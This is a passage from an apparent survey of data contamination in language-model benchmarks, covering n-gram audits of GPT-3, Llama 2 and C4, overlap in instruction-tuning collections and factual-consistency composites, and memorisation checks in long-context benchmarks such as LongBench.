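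The audit can also miss paraphrases. The two Natural Questions items about who played Pink in *The Wall* share at most four consecutive words, so a search for runs of 8 to 13 words could not connect them. The GPT-3 audit flagged 1.4% of the Natural Questions test set, whereas Lewis and colleagues found that 32.5% of a sample from that test set had paraphrases in the dataset's own training split. The two figures concern different training texts, so they do not prove that GPT-3 trained on the paraphrases, but they show that a low n-gram count is compatible with a great deal of repetition.

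Searching for shorter runs of matching text catches more altered copies but also more coincidences. *SRPO* (2026) reports three eight-token matches between its training data and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. All three were common mathematical phrases, such as "find the value of x such that". In *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), the rate used to calibrate the threshold fell from 64.5% to 3.1% as the run length *n* rose from 8 to 13. The paper calls 13 "an operational threshold, not a validated optimum".

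### The Llama 2 audit

In *Llama 2*, which describes a family of models from Meta, Touvron and colleagues (2023) replaced the single-match rule with a measure of how much of each item was in the training data. They counted a token as contaminated if it belonged to a matching run of more than ten tokens, and calculated the percentage of such tokens in each item. A run could differ from the training text in up to four places, but not in its first ten tokens. This allows for small formatting differences but still misses most paraphrases.

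They then compared items with less than 20% contaminated tokens to the rest, and did the same for items with at least 80%. They concluded that contamination had affected a benchmark only if the model did worse on the cleanest items and better on the most contaminated ones, both by more than chance would explain. They repeated the analysis with minimum run lengths of up to 50 tokens, because an item can have many short matches in different documents even if the model never trained on the whole item.

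Only two benchmarks, HellaSwag and MMLU, met this standard. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most likely of four endings to a short text. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the effect there was clearest in the humanities. The table compares accuracy for the smallest and largest models, which have 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

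| Benchmark | Model | Items under 80% contaminated | Items at least 80% contaminated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 7B | 72.4 | 83.7 | 11.3 |
| HellaSwag | 70B | 81.6 | 92.2 | 10.6 |
| MMLU, humanities | 7B | 41.1 | 56.9 | 15.8 |
| MMLU, humanities | 70B | 62.7 | 85.8 | 23.1 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 70B | 67.7 | 78.2 | 10.5 |

The most contaminated items make up 10.9% of MMLU, so the estimated inflation for the 70B model is 0.109 × 10.5, or about 1.1 points. For HellaSwag it is about 0.9 points. Both amounts are small, and differences in difficulty may account for part of them. The small and large models have almost the same gap on HellaSwag, which by Brown and colleagues' reasoning about PIQA suggests that the flagged items are easier. In the humanities, the large model has a much wider gap. This is consistent with it having memorised more, but a larger model could also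 gain more on easy questions for other reasons.

*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) criticises the Llama 2 audit as incomplete because it gives figures for only two benchmarks, HellaSwag and MMLU. Its own check found contamination in 8.3% of HellaSwag and 8.7% of MMLU, similar to the 8.4% and 11% that Touvron and colleagues reported. For Llama 3 a year later, Meta's researchers returned to matching runs of eight tokens and found so many matches in MMLU that they could not estimate how much contamination had raised the model's score.

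### Misread figures

Some later papers misreport the GPT-3 audit. The audit flagged 28.6% of PIQA and 3% of COPA, a small test of cause and effect, but *CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) gives contamination rates of 89.9% and 100%, which are GPT-3's accuracies on the flagged items. The audit classed 57% of LAMBADA's test items as clean, but Sanh and colleagues write that 57% were in GPT-3's training set.

In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) cite the correct figure of over 90% as evidence of widespread contamination, but do not mention that only the passages matched. In *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024) describe a public register that counts any overlap above 0% as contamination. The register lists QuAC, DROP and SQuAD 2.0 as contaminated for GPT-3, alongside datasets whose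 answers may have leaked. Sainz and colleagues advise readers to check how contributors collected the evidence for each entry.

### Instruction-tuning collections

Developers also trained models on the source datasets deliberately. In instruction tuning, they use templates to rewrite many datasets as instructions, then fine-tune a model on the results so that it learns to follow instructions for new tasks. For a dataset of passages and summaries, a template might put the passage after a request to summarise it and use the reference summary as the desired output. Developers can apply multiple templates to the same item to create several training examples with different wording.

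Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset used to train FLAN. The Public Pool of Prompts, or P3, had 2,073 templates for 177 datasets when Sanh and colleagues described it. Some of these templates reverse the original task, for example by asking the model to write a document from its summary. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) merged the data from FLAN, P3 and another large collection, Super-Natural Instructions, and added further datasets. The merged collection, Flan 2022, has about 15 million examples from 1,836 tasks.

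Sanh and colleagues used part of P3 to train a model called T0 and published a list of its datasets. They left out any dataset on which Brown and colleagues had tested GPT-3, to keep the comparison between the two models fair. They added many of those datasets for a second version, T0+, and most of SuperGLUE for a third, T0++. Five of the datasets on their list later became part of LongBench:

| Dataset | Task | T0 | T0+ and T0++ |
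|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine two Wikipedia articles | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-News | Summaries of several news articles | Yes | Yes |
| SAMSum | Summaries of chat conversations | Yes | Yes |
| TREC | Sorting questions by type | Yes | Yes |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | No | Yes |

Flan 2022 includes all of P3's datasets, so it contains these five. LongBench also draws on NarrativeQA, Qasper, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue, GovReport and QMSum, none of which is on the T0 list. Other collections may include them, since Super-Natural Instructions alone has about 1,600 tasks.

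The copy of HotpotQA in P3 comes from KILT, so the lineage graph gains a path from HotpotQA through KILT and P3 to Flan 2022. The HotpotQA articles were too long for T0's input, so Sanh and colleagues removed them and trained the model to answer from memory, given only the question. A long-context benchmark is supposed to prevent models from answering this way.

### Ordinary training or contamination?

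There is a good case for treating this as ordinary training, because publishers release training splits for this purpose and the models learn more than patterns specific to particular datasets. Longpre and colleagues tested models on tasks included in their collection ("held-in") and on benchmarks they had left out ("held-out"). Held-in scores peaked at around 200 training tasks, while held-out scores generally kept rising up to more than 1,800. If the models were only learning to imitate familiar datasets, the extra tasks should not have helped with unfamiliar benchmarks.

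One argument against including a benchmark's training split in the training text is that it can greatly raise the score on that benchmark's test. Sanh and colleagues measured average accuracy on HellaSwag across several templates. T0, which had not trained on HellaSwag, scored 33.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. T0+, which had trained on its training split, scored 86.1%. On StoryCloze, a similar task that neither version trained on, the score rose only from 92.4% to 96.4%, so most of the jump on HellaSwag probably came from HellaSwag's own training data. Comparing the two models' HellaSwag scores would therefore be a poor way to judge which is better at choosing sensible endings in general. Sanh and colleagues greyed out such results in their tables to show that the task was not new to the model.

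A large gain from training on a dataset's training split is not in itself contamination. Longpre and colleagues call the result a held-in score, and this label is enough to prevent a misleading comparison with models that never trained on the dataset.

Training only on a dataset's training split still causes contamination when a training question paraphrases a test question, because the model has trained on the test item's content and its answer. T0+ trained on TriviaQA and WebQuestions, and Lewis and colleagues had found that roughly three in ten of the test questions they sampled from these datasets had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training split. The exact shares may differ in P3, which used its own copy of TriviaQA, but any collection that includes a dataset's training split inherits this overlap.

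Developers can also load the wrong split. The register that Sainz and colleagues describe has an entry for xP3, a multilingual successor to P3 that reportedly included validation data from the translation benchmark FLORES as training examples. Anyone can find such a mistake in a public collection, but when a developer does not disclose its fine-tuning data, outsiders cannot check for one or tell whether a HotpotQA score is held-in.

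## Summarisation datasets and the factual-consistency benchmarks built from them, 2018 to 2024

Summarisation datasets usually take their reference summaries from the web page that carries the article, because paying people to summarise hundreds of thousands of texts would cost too much. An article and its summary can therefore appear together online even where no one has copied the dataset, whereas a HotpotQA question appears beside its answer only in copies of the dataset. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with the bullet-point highlights that CNN and the Daily Mail published beside them. XSum, from 2018, uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the reference summary. TIFU collects stories of personal blunders from a Reddit forum. Its short version uses the post's title as the summary, and its long version uses the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") line that many writers add. GovReport,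 later part of LongBench, uses the summaries that US government agencies publish with their reports.

A crawler that saves one of these pages collects the input and the target output together, even if nobody has uploaded the dataset. As with TriviaQA, withholding the test answers would not prevent this.

The order of the text on the page may also matter, because a language model learns to continue text. A TL;DR line usually follows the story, so training on the page is close to training on the test item. In a BBC article the summary comes first, so the model learns to continue from the summary to the article. It can still memorise the summary, but it isn't directly trained to produce it from the article.

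### The C4 audit

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, measured how many of these targets were in C4, a corpus of about 156 billion tokens taken from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. They counted a target only if its whole text appeared in C4, ignoring capitalisation and punctuation. This is stricter than n-gram matching and misses copies with even one changed word.

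Input contamination occurs when the training data contain a test input without its label, and input-and-label contamination occurs when they contain both. In summarisation, the label is the reference summary. The table shows the datasets whose target text was searched for in the training data.

| Dataset | Target text | Items | Found in C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFU, short | Title of a Reddit post | 79,740 | 24.9% |
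| XSum | Opening sentence of a news article | 11,334 | 15.5% |
| AMR-to-text | Sentence that expresses a graph of its meaning | 1,371 | 10.4% |
| LAMA Google-RE | Fact with the missing word filled in | 5,528 | 5.7% |
| LAMA T-REx | Fact with the missing word filled in | 34,014 | 4.6% |
| WikiBio | Biography written from a table of facts | 72,831 | 3.7% |
| TIFU, long | TL;DR line | 42,139 | 1.9% |

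Dodge and colleagues list these results under input-and-label contamination, but they searched only for the target. The XSum figure is therefore the share of test summaries found in C4, whether or not C4 also contains the articles. It probably does in most cases, since each summary is the first sentence of its article, but other websites also quote opening sentences.

The XSum matches are too specific to be stock phrases. One reports that a court found two men liable for the Omagh bombing, and another that Peterborough United had signed a forward from Stockport. Chance matches are more likely for TIFU's titles, which can be only a few words long. Long summaries match less often, perhaps because they have more places where a copy can differ.

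C4's filters delete lines that do not end in punctuation, which would remove many titles and bullet points. Less heavily filtered corpora may therefore contain more target summaries. Dodge and colleagues name CNN/DailyMail as an example of a dataset built from web text, but do not report a contamination rate for it.

Among the input texts of GLUE's tasks, the highest and lowest rates of appearance in C4 both come from QNLI, where a model judges whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question. C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions. The GPT-3 audit had found a similar pattern with SQuAD, whose passages appeared in the training data without their questions.

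Dodge and colleagues also looked for uploaded copies of datasets. They took phrases from the many GLUE and SuperGLUE datasets they found on GitHub and searched for them in the unfiltered crawl, but none of the matches was a copy of a dataset. The search therefore found no uploaded classification labels in this snapshot, although ordinary web pages in it contained thousands of summarisation targets.

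The register that Sainz and colleagues describe lists XSum as contaminated in four training corpora, including C4, and for three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Neither the register nor the C4 audit shows how much this contamination raises a model's summarisation score.

### From reference summaries to consistency labels

A model that reproduces a reference summary from memory gets a perfect ROUGE-L score, but the summary may not be faithful to the article. In XSum, the reference summary is the article's opening sentence, which is removed from the model's input, and the remaining text does not always repeat the details in that sentence.

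The XSumFaith dataset contains human judgments of 2,500 summaries of XSum articles, 500 of them the original references. According to *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark that includes this dataset, only 10.2% of the summaries are consistent with their articles. That is 255 summaries, so at least 245 of the 500 references must contain something their articles do not support.

Researchers developed datasets like XSumFaith to test detectors, programs that judge whether a summary is faithful to its source. An item consists of an article, a summary (usually machine-written) and the answer, a human label of "consistent" or "inconsistent". The label does not appear on the original news page, so a web crawl of news sites causes only source-text overlap, while a copy of the annotated dataset exposes the full item.

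*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) classes a summary as inconsistent if it adds a detail that the article does not contain, even if the detail is true. A detector trained on news of the event may accept that detail and wrongly class the summary as consistent.

### Four composites

Laban and colleagues built the SummaC benchmark from six datasets: CoGenSumm, XSumFaith, Polytope, FactCC, SummEval and FRANK. XSumFaith uses XSum articles, FRANK uses both XSum and CNN/DailyMail, and the other four use CNN/DailyMail.

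Laban and colleagues kept existing splits where they found them, but for XSumFaith, Polytope and SummEval, they put even-numbered rows in the validation split and odd-numbered rows in the test split. SummEval has at least 16 summaries of each of its 100 articles, so this method can put summaries of the same article in both splits. The effect is probably small when researchers use the validation split only to choose a threshold (the score above which a summary counts as "consistent"), because a single number cannot hold the content of an article.

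*TRUE* covers more tasks and uses eleven datasets. Five contain news summaries: FRANK, SummEval, XSumFaith (listed as MNBM), and two parts of QAGS, one from CNN/DailyMail and one from XSum. BEGIN, Q² and DialFact cover dialogue, FEVER and VitaminC cover fact verification, and PAWS covers paraphrases. BEGIN and Q² both contain output from dialogue systems trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, and VitaminC includes revised FEVER items. *TRUE* uses existing splits and reports its main results on development data.

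Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, built AggreFact on SummaC. They dropped CoGenSumm, kept the other five datasets with SummaC's splits, and added QAGS, CLIFF, Goyal'21 and Cao'22. Cao'22 already had splits, and they divided the other three by odd and even rows. They also grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them, because errors from older systems are easier to detect.

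*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, which has ten parts. Two are AggreFact's CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries from newer systems, and two more are TofuEval's summaries of interviews and council meetings. The rest are WiCE, REVEAL, ClaimVerify, FactCheck-GPT, ExpertQA and LFQA, which test claims from Wikipedia or answers from language models and search engines. The two news parts contain only 1,116 of the 12,949 test items but determine a fifth of the overall score, because each part has equal weight.

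Four of the parts had no splits that *MiniCheck* could reuse, so it divided each randomly into halves, keeping all responses to the same query in the same half. LFQA's questions come from ELI5, so paraphrased questions like those Krishna and colleagues found may still appear in both halves.

| Composite | Source datasets or parts | With CNN/DailyMail or XSum articles | Removal of duplicates across datasets |
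|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 6 | 6 | None described |
| TRUE | 11 | 5 | None described |
| AggreFact | 9 | 9 | Yes, with conflicting labels corrected by hand |
| LLM-AggreFact | 10 | 2 | Only what AggreFact had already removed |

LLM-AggreFact descends from CNN/DailyMail through SummEval, SummaC and AggreFact. A developer who wants to avoid training a factual-consistency detector on the test articles would have to trace them back through these datasets to CNN/DailyMail.

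### One summary in two datasets

In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) collected labels for summaries of 250 CNN/DailyMail articles and 250 XSum articles. They used summaries that other researchers had already released, including 1,000 that four systems had generated for the XSum articles. According to Tang and colleagues, XSumFaith covers the same XSum summaries.

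Tang and colleagues quote a faulty summary in which a magnitude-7.5 earthquake halts shale gas drilling in Lancashire. If one of the four systems wrote it, XSumFaith would contain the BBC article, the summary and a label, and FRANK would contain the same article and summary with a label from different annotators. SummaC includes both datasets, so the item would count twice. One copy could be in XSumFaith's validation split and the other in FRANK's test split.

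When Tang and colleagues removed duplicates from AggreFact, they found 100 summaries with different labels in different datasets. Of these, 98 were in both FRANK and XSumFaith, and the other two were in both FRANK and SummEval. They decided on the correct labels themselves.

The published counts suggest an overlap of up to 1,000 items. SummaC has 2,246 items from FRANK, while AggreFact has 1,246, all from CNN/DailyMail. The difference equals the number of XSum items in FRANK. If all 1,000 were duplicates, the two teams of annotators disagreed on about one in ten. A detector that always gives the same answer for the same summary must get one copy wrong in each pair on which the annotators disagreed.

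AggreFact may still contain some duplicates. Tang and colleagues say Goyal'21's 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries came from FactCC, but AggreFact includes all 50 as well as the same 1,434 FactCC items as SummaC. Either the 50 came from a part of FactCC that SummaC did not use, or the search for duplicates missed them, perhaps because of small formatting differences.

LLM-AggreFact avoids the overlap between FRANK and XSumFaith because its restriction to newer systems excludes all of XSumFaith's machine-written summaries, which came from older systems.

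### Detectors tested on relatives of their training data

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021), Goyal and Durrett compared human-labelled and synthetic data for training detectors. They trained a version of their detector, DAE, on XSumFaith's labels. Tang and colleagues therefore left out DAE's results on XSumFaith. Leaving out XSumFaith would not be enough in SummaC, because DAE would still be tested on the same summaries in FRANK. In the earthquake example, DAE would have been trained on the article, the summary and one of the two labels.

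DAE had the highest balanced accuracy on AggreFact's remaining XSum datasets, scoring 70.2 while the next best detector scored 65.0. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing gives 50. On CNN/DailyMail summaries from equally recent systems, DAE scored 65.4 and another detector scored 70.2.

Shared articles are unlikely to explain DAE's lead on XSum. XSumFaith covers 500 articles, and XSum's test split has 11,334. If the other teams drew their articles at random from that split, about 4.4% of theirs would also be in XSumFaith. If DAE would have scored 65 without this overlap, even getting every summary of the shared articles right would raise its score by only 0.044 × (100 − 65), or about 1.5 points. A more probable explanation is that DAE had learned what errors in XSum summaries look like.

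Other detectors also share a source with their test data. *TrueTeacher* (2023) compares detectors trained on different datasets by testing them on *TRUE*'s news-summary datasets, most of which use CNN/DailyMail articles. Two of the training sets, FactCC's synthetic data and DocNLI, also use CNN/DailyMail articles, and DocNLI uses their reference summaries as examples of consistent text.

A detector's high score on a dataset related to its training data can be misleading evidence of inflation. In Laban and colleagues' results, a detector trained on FactCC's synthetic data scored 75.9 on FactCC and averaged 60.2 on the other five datasets in SummaC, a gap of about 16 points. But their own detector, SummaC-ZS, also scored 14 points higher on FactCC than on the other five, with no training on FactCC, and QuestEval scored three points lower. Because the gap varies so much between detectors, the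 16 points cannot be attributed to the training data alone.

*TRUE* has a clearer case of contamination. SummaC-ZS uses a language model trained on the VitaminC dataset, and its closest competitor uses one trained on ANLI. The table gives ROC AUC, the percentage chance that a detector ranks a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one.

| Test data | SummaC-ZS | ANLI detector |
|---|---|---|
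| VitaminC | 97.9 | 88.3 |
| FEVER | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| Average of the other nine datasets | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| Average of all eleven | 84.0 | 83.1 |

*TRUE* leaves VitaminC and FEVER out of its average to make the comparison fairer, and this changes which of the two detectors scores higher. SummaC-ZS leads by almost ten points on VitaminC, which it was trained on, but has no lead on FEVER, although VitaminC includes revised FEVER items. The two detectors also differ in size and design, so the lead on VitaminC does not directly measure how much training on that dataset raised the score.

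In one case, researchers removed the related training data and tested again, though for a different purpose. To train the MiniCheck-FT5 detector, its developers took about 400 Wikipedia claims, some from WiCE, and had GPT-4 write documents that did or did not support them. *MiniCheck* reports that without these examples, the detector's average on LLM-AggreFact fell from 74.7 to 72.7, but its score on WiCE rose from 72.2 to 75.5. This gives no sign that the shared claims inflated the WiCE score, but the evidence is weak because WiCE has only 358 test items and the training examples did not include its original documents.

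### A way to measure the inflation

None of the papers on these four benchmarks measures how much shared articles or summaries inflate scores. Researchers could measure this using XSumFaith and FRANK, with little new data. About half of XSumFaith's 2,000 machine-written summaries appear to be in FRANK. A researcher could train one detector on that half and an otherwise identical detector on the other half, then test both on FRANK's XSum summaries.

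Both detectors would have had the same amount of training on XSum articles and on labels from the same annotators. The difference between their scores would therefore estimate *e* − *u* in the inflation formula, and *c* would be the share of duplicated items in a composite's test set. Measuring how much of the effect comes from the article alone would require a third detector, trained on FRANK's articles paired with newly labelled summaries that are not in FRANK.

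The test could detect only a fairly large effect, because few of the XSum summaries are consistent. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 92% of them, which leaves about 80 without errors. If a detector classified 70% of consistent and inconsistent summaries alike correctly, its balanced accuracy would have a standard error of about 2.7 points.

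## Long-context benchmarks assembled from old datasets, 2022 to 2023

A language model's context window is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can process at once. In spring 2023 many leading models had windows of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, enough for a few thousand words. By the end of the year OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could take 128,000 tokens and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 could take 200,000, as Liu, Yu and colleagues recount in *A Survey on Transformer Context Extension* (2025).

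Existing tests used texts that were far too short for long-context models. Shaham, Ivgi and colleagues point out in *ZeroSCROLLS* (2023) that inputs in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022, averaged 77 words. Long Range Arena, another benchmark, cut every text off at less than 1,000 words. Researchers also used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. According to *SCROLLS* (2022), perplexity depends mostly on nearby words, and hiding distant words from a model can even improve it.

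Writing new questions about long documents takes time because somebody has to read the documents. The books and film scripts in NarrativeQA, a dataset from 2018, average about 51,700 words, or nearly three and a half hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The people who wrote its questions worked from Wikipedia plot summaries instead. By 2022, anyone could download NarrativeQA and several other datasets of long documents, with questions, answers and splits, so a benchmark developer only had to clean them and put them into one format.

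### SCROLLS, ZeroSCROLLS and L-Eval

*SCROLLS* combines seven such datasets. GovReport, SummScreenFD (television episodes) and QMSum (meetings) test summarisation. NarrativeQA, Qasper (scientific papers) and QuALITY (mostly stories) test question answering, and ContractNLI tests whether a statement follows from a contract. Its developers kept the original splits and removed some faulty items, such as GovReport summaries that appeared word for word in their reports. They did not compare the items with any model's pretraining data. Most researchers who used the benchmark fine-tuned a separate model on each training split, so overlap between splits was the obvious form of contamination to guard against.

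The SCROLLS website keeps the test answers private and scores the outputs that developers upload. Other copies of the answers are still public, since GovReport's summaries are on government websites and SummScreenFD's come from Wikipedia and TVMaze, a television site.

For ZeroSCROLLS, Shaham and colleagues kept six of these datasets, dropped the training data and limited each task to 500 items to keep testing affordable. They added two existing datasets, SQuALITY and MuSiQue, and wrote two new tasks based on old texts. In one, a model works out what percentage of 50 hotel reviews are positive. In the other, it puts a book's shuffled chapter summaries back in order. A model may well know the plots of these books, but only GPT-4, with 60.5 points, beat the 50 expected from a random order.

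MuSiQue helps detect answers recalled from memory because it pairs each question with a version whose paragraphs do not contain the answer. The correct output for that version is "unanswerable", so a remembered answer scores zero. Shaham and colleagues included 100 of these unanswerable questions among their 500 MuSiQue items. LongBench also uses MuSiQue, but its instructions do not offer "unanswerable" as an answer.

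"Zero-shot" in the benchmark's name means that the prompt contains no solved examples, but the model may still have trained on similar datasets. Flan-UL2, a model fine-tuned on Google's instruction collection, outscored GPT-4 by 6.2 points on Qasper and 10.2 on MuSiQue. When Shaham and colleagues checked 100 answers per dataset by hand, ignoring format, GPT-4 scored higher on Qasper and the gap on MuSiQue narrowed. GPT-4 had often written full sentences where the instructions called for a phrase, which lowers F1. Training on older question-answering datasets may have taught Flan-UL2 the expected length of an answer.

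An, Gong and colleagues (2023) did more work by hand for *L-Eval*, a benchmark of 20 tasks with 508 documents and over 2,000 questions or instructions. They wrote four tasks from scratch and cleaned or re-annotated the other 16. The introduction counts four re-annotated tasks and 12 cleaned ones, but the table of tasks marks five as re-annotated, which leaves 11 cleaned.

To find faulty items, they gave each document and question to Claude and compared its answer with the reference. If the two differed greatly, or if Claude found no answer in the document, they corrected or removed the item. This helps catch wrong references and unanswerable questions but not contamination, because an answer Claude had memorized would match the reference as well as one it found in the document.

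Two of the new tasks limit how much a model can rely on memory. For one, An and colleagues renamed the functions in well-known Python code. For the other, they wrote true-or-false questions about science fiction stories, most with answers that contradict the real world. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 64.8% on the science fiction questions and GPT-4 scored 75.0%, where guessing would give about 50%. With only 64 questions, a score near 65% has a standard error of about six points, so the gap between the two models is uncertain.

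The table includes LongBench for comparison.

| Benchmark | Datasets reused with little change | Adapted or re-annotated | New | Test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCROLLS (2022) | 7 | 0 | 0 | Private |
| ZeroSCROLLS (2023) | 8 | 0 | 2 | Private |
| L-Eval (2023) | 11 | 5 | 4 | Public |
| LongBench (2023) | 6 | 10 | 5 | Public |

GovReport, QMSum, Qasper and NarrativeQA are in all four benchmarks. A model trained on their test items could therefore get inflated scores on all four, so good results on several of the benchmarks are not independent evidence of ability. The overlap also makes the first two benchmarks' test answers less secret, because LongBench may publish an answer that SCROLLS withholds.

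### The contents of LongBench

LongBench has 4,750 items in English, Chinese and programming languages, from 21 datasets in six categories. English inputs average 6,711 words.

| Category | Reused or adapted datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Single-document questions | NarrativeQA, Qasper | MultiFieldQA in English and in Chinese |
| Multi-document questions | HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue, DuReader | None |
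| Summarisation | GovReport, QMSum, MultiNews, VCSUM | None |
| Few-shot learning | TREC, TriviaQA, SAMSum, LSHT | None |
| Synthetic tasks | None | PassageCount, PassageRetrieval in English and in Chinese |
| Code completion | LCC, RepoBench-P | None |

The new datasets pair new questions with old texts. For MultiFieldQA, three doctoral students wrote 350 questions about documents from Wikipedia, arXiv, government websites and other sources, including C4, a training corpus. Models had therefore probably trained on many of the documents, but not on the questions. Each item took about five minutes to write, or about 29 hours for the whole set, so writing new questions did not take much work, at least for documents of this length.

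### Lengthening a HotpotQA item

Bai and colleagues replaced the ten paragraphs of a HotpotQA item with the complete Wikipedia passages that contain them. They started with the passages containing the evidence, added irrelevant ones until the input reached a maximum length, and shuffled them all. The inputs average 9,151 words.

For the Malfunkshun question, the model would get full-length texts about Mother Love Bone and the Malfunkshun album, mixed with texts on other subjects. It would have more text to search, but the question, the answer and the facts that link them are unchanged, so a model that has memorized the answer can give it without using any of the 9,000 words.

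Longer passages can also make a question easier. HotpotQA's crowd workers wrote questions that required two particular paragraphs. But the full text about Mother Love Bone, for example, may well mention that its singer had been in Malfunkshun, in which case the model needs only one of the two passages. Bai and colleagues do not report checking for such shortcuts.

### What sampling from test splits protects against

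Because models might have trained on the source datasets' training splits, Bai and colleagues took their items from the test splits, except for VCSUM, whose test split was too small. (For HotpotQA this probably meant the public validation split, because the test answers are secret.)

Fine-tuning a model only on the training splits of HotpotQA or TriviaQA does not expose it to the exact items in LongBench, because LongBench does not take its items from those splits.

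The rule does not keep test items out of pretraining data. GovReport's summaries, for example, are online whichever split they belong to. The rule also does not remove paraphrases of test questions from the training splits, or the general advantage of training on similar questions.

Bai and colleagues drew items at random for the main LongBench benchmark, to keep the natural mix of lengths. For a second version, LongBench-E, they drew similar numbers of short, medium and long items. Liu and colleagues list these sampling methods among strategies against leakage, but only the choice of split makes it less likely that a model has trained on an item.

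### Training examples as context

Four tasks have long inputs only because their prompts contain many solved examples. For each test item, Bai and colleagues drew a random number of examples from the dataset's training split: 100 to 600 for TREC, 10 to 100 for SAMSum, 10 to 40 for the Chinese news dataset LSHT, and 2 to 24 for TriviaQA.

This does not reveal the test answers, except in the rare case where an example paraphrases the test question. However, the task is meant to measure whether a model can learn from the examples in its prompt, and a model fine-tuned on TREC's training split needs those examples much less because it already knows how to sort questions by type.

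Even a model without such training hardly needs the long context in the TriviaQA task, because the test question comes with its own passage and the other examples mainly show the format. On LongBench-E, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 scored 81.9 on TriviaQA inputs of up to 4,000 words and 83.4 on inputs above 8,000. Its window holds only 4,096 tokens, so it could not process most of the text in the longer inputs.

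### Answering without the documents

Bai and colleagues tested how well models could answer from memory. They gave three models only the questions from the eight question-answering datasets and compared the scores with those the models got when they also had the documents. The scores are F1, except for DuReader, which uses ROUGE-L.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, without | With | Llama2-7B-chat, without | With | ChatGLM2-6B-32k, without | With |
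|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 31.7 | 51.6 | 25.5 | 25.4 | 17.0 | 45.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.9 | 37.7 | 28.2 | 32.8 | 19.9 | 34.0 |
| MuSiQue | 15.0 | 26.9 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 21.9 |
| DuReader | 17.1 | 28.7 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 16.9 | 37.6 |
| NarrativeQA | 4.7 | 23.6 | 7.9 | 18.7 | 8.9 | 21.1 |
| Qasper | 12.4 | 43.3 | 12.5 | 19.2 | 14.2 | 31.5 |
| MultiFieldQA, English | 15.7 | 52.3 | 16.4 | 36.8 | 12.5 | 46.2 |
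| MultiFieldQA, Chinese | 10.9 | 61.2 | 5.1 | 11.9 | 20.4 | 51.6 |

Without being given the documents, GPT-3.5 reached 61% of its full score on HotpotQA and 30%, or 15.7 points, on the English questions in MultiFieldQA. The MultiFieldQA questions were newly written, so those 15.7 points cannot come from memorised questions. They give some idea of how much general knowledge, familiarity with the documents and partial word matches can contribute.

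Differences between the questions in the two datasets could explain some or all of the other 16 points on HotpotQA, which has many questions about well-known people and works, and some with only two possible answers. Bai and colleagues think the closed-book scores are high probably because HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue all come from Wikipedia, a common source of training data. That would be source-text overlap, but they did not test this explanation. A fairer comparison would use new questions of the same type about the same Wikipedia articles. If models did just as well on those without the documents, knowledge of Wikipedia would be enough to explain the scores.

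A low closed-book score does not rule out contamination either. NarrativeQA's questions come from Wikipedia plot summaries of books and films, so models have probably trained on text that answers many of them. Yet GPT-3.5 scored only 4.7, probably in part because a question about a character's motives often does not identify the book. Similarly, a QMSum query about what "the group" discussed does not identify the meeting. Given the text, a model may recognise the book and recall the answer, and the closed-book test would not detect this.

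Llama 2's short context window, rather than reliance on memory alone, is probably the main reason it scored no better on HotpotQA with the documents (25.4) than without them (25.5). When an input was too long, Bai and colleagues cut out the middle. Llama 2's window holds roughly 3,000 words, a third of the average HotpotQA input. If the two necessary pieces of evidence are at random places in the input, both remain after the cut in about one item in nine.

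The model did better when it received more of the evidence. It scored 34.7 when a search program selected the seven most relevant 200-word chunks, and 36.8 on LongBench-E's HotpotQA items of up to 4,000 words.

### The difference score

To separate the use of the documents from memorization, Bai and colleagues suggest subtracting a model's closed-book score from its score with the documents. By this measure, GPT-3.5 gets 19.9 on HotpotQA and Llama 2 gets −0.1.

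Subtracting the share of questions a model can answer from memory can show a steeper relative decline with length than the ordinary score does. GPT-3.5 scored 64.6 on LongBench-E's shortest HotpotQA items and 50.9 on the longest, a drop of 21%. If it could answer 31.7% of both groups from memory, the difference score fell from 32.9 to 19.2, a drop of 42%.

The difference score also changes the ranking of models. GPT-3.5 has a higher ordinary score than ChatGLM2-6B-32k on three of the four multi-document datasets, but ChatGLM2 has the higher difference score on all four. On HotpotQA, the difference scores are 28.1 for ChatGLM2 and 19.9 for GPT-3.5. This does not necessarily mean that ChatGLM2 is better at using the documents, because a model may be able to answer the same question both from memory and from the documents.

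Treat the scores as percentages of questions answered correctly. Let *m* be the percentage that a model can answer from memory, *r* the percentage it can answer by reading, and *b* the percentage it can answer either way. If the documents never cause it to lose a remembered answer, then:

score with documents = *m* + *r* − *b*

difference score = *r* − *b*

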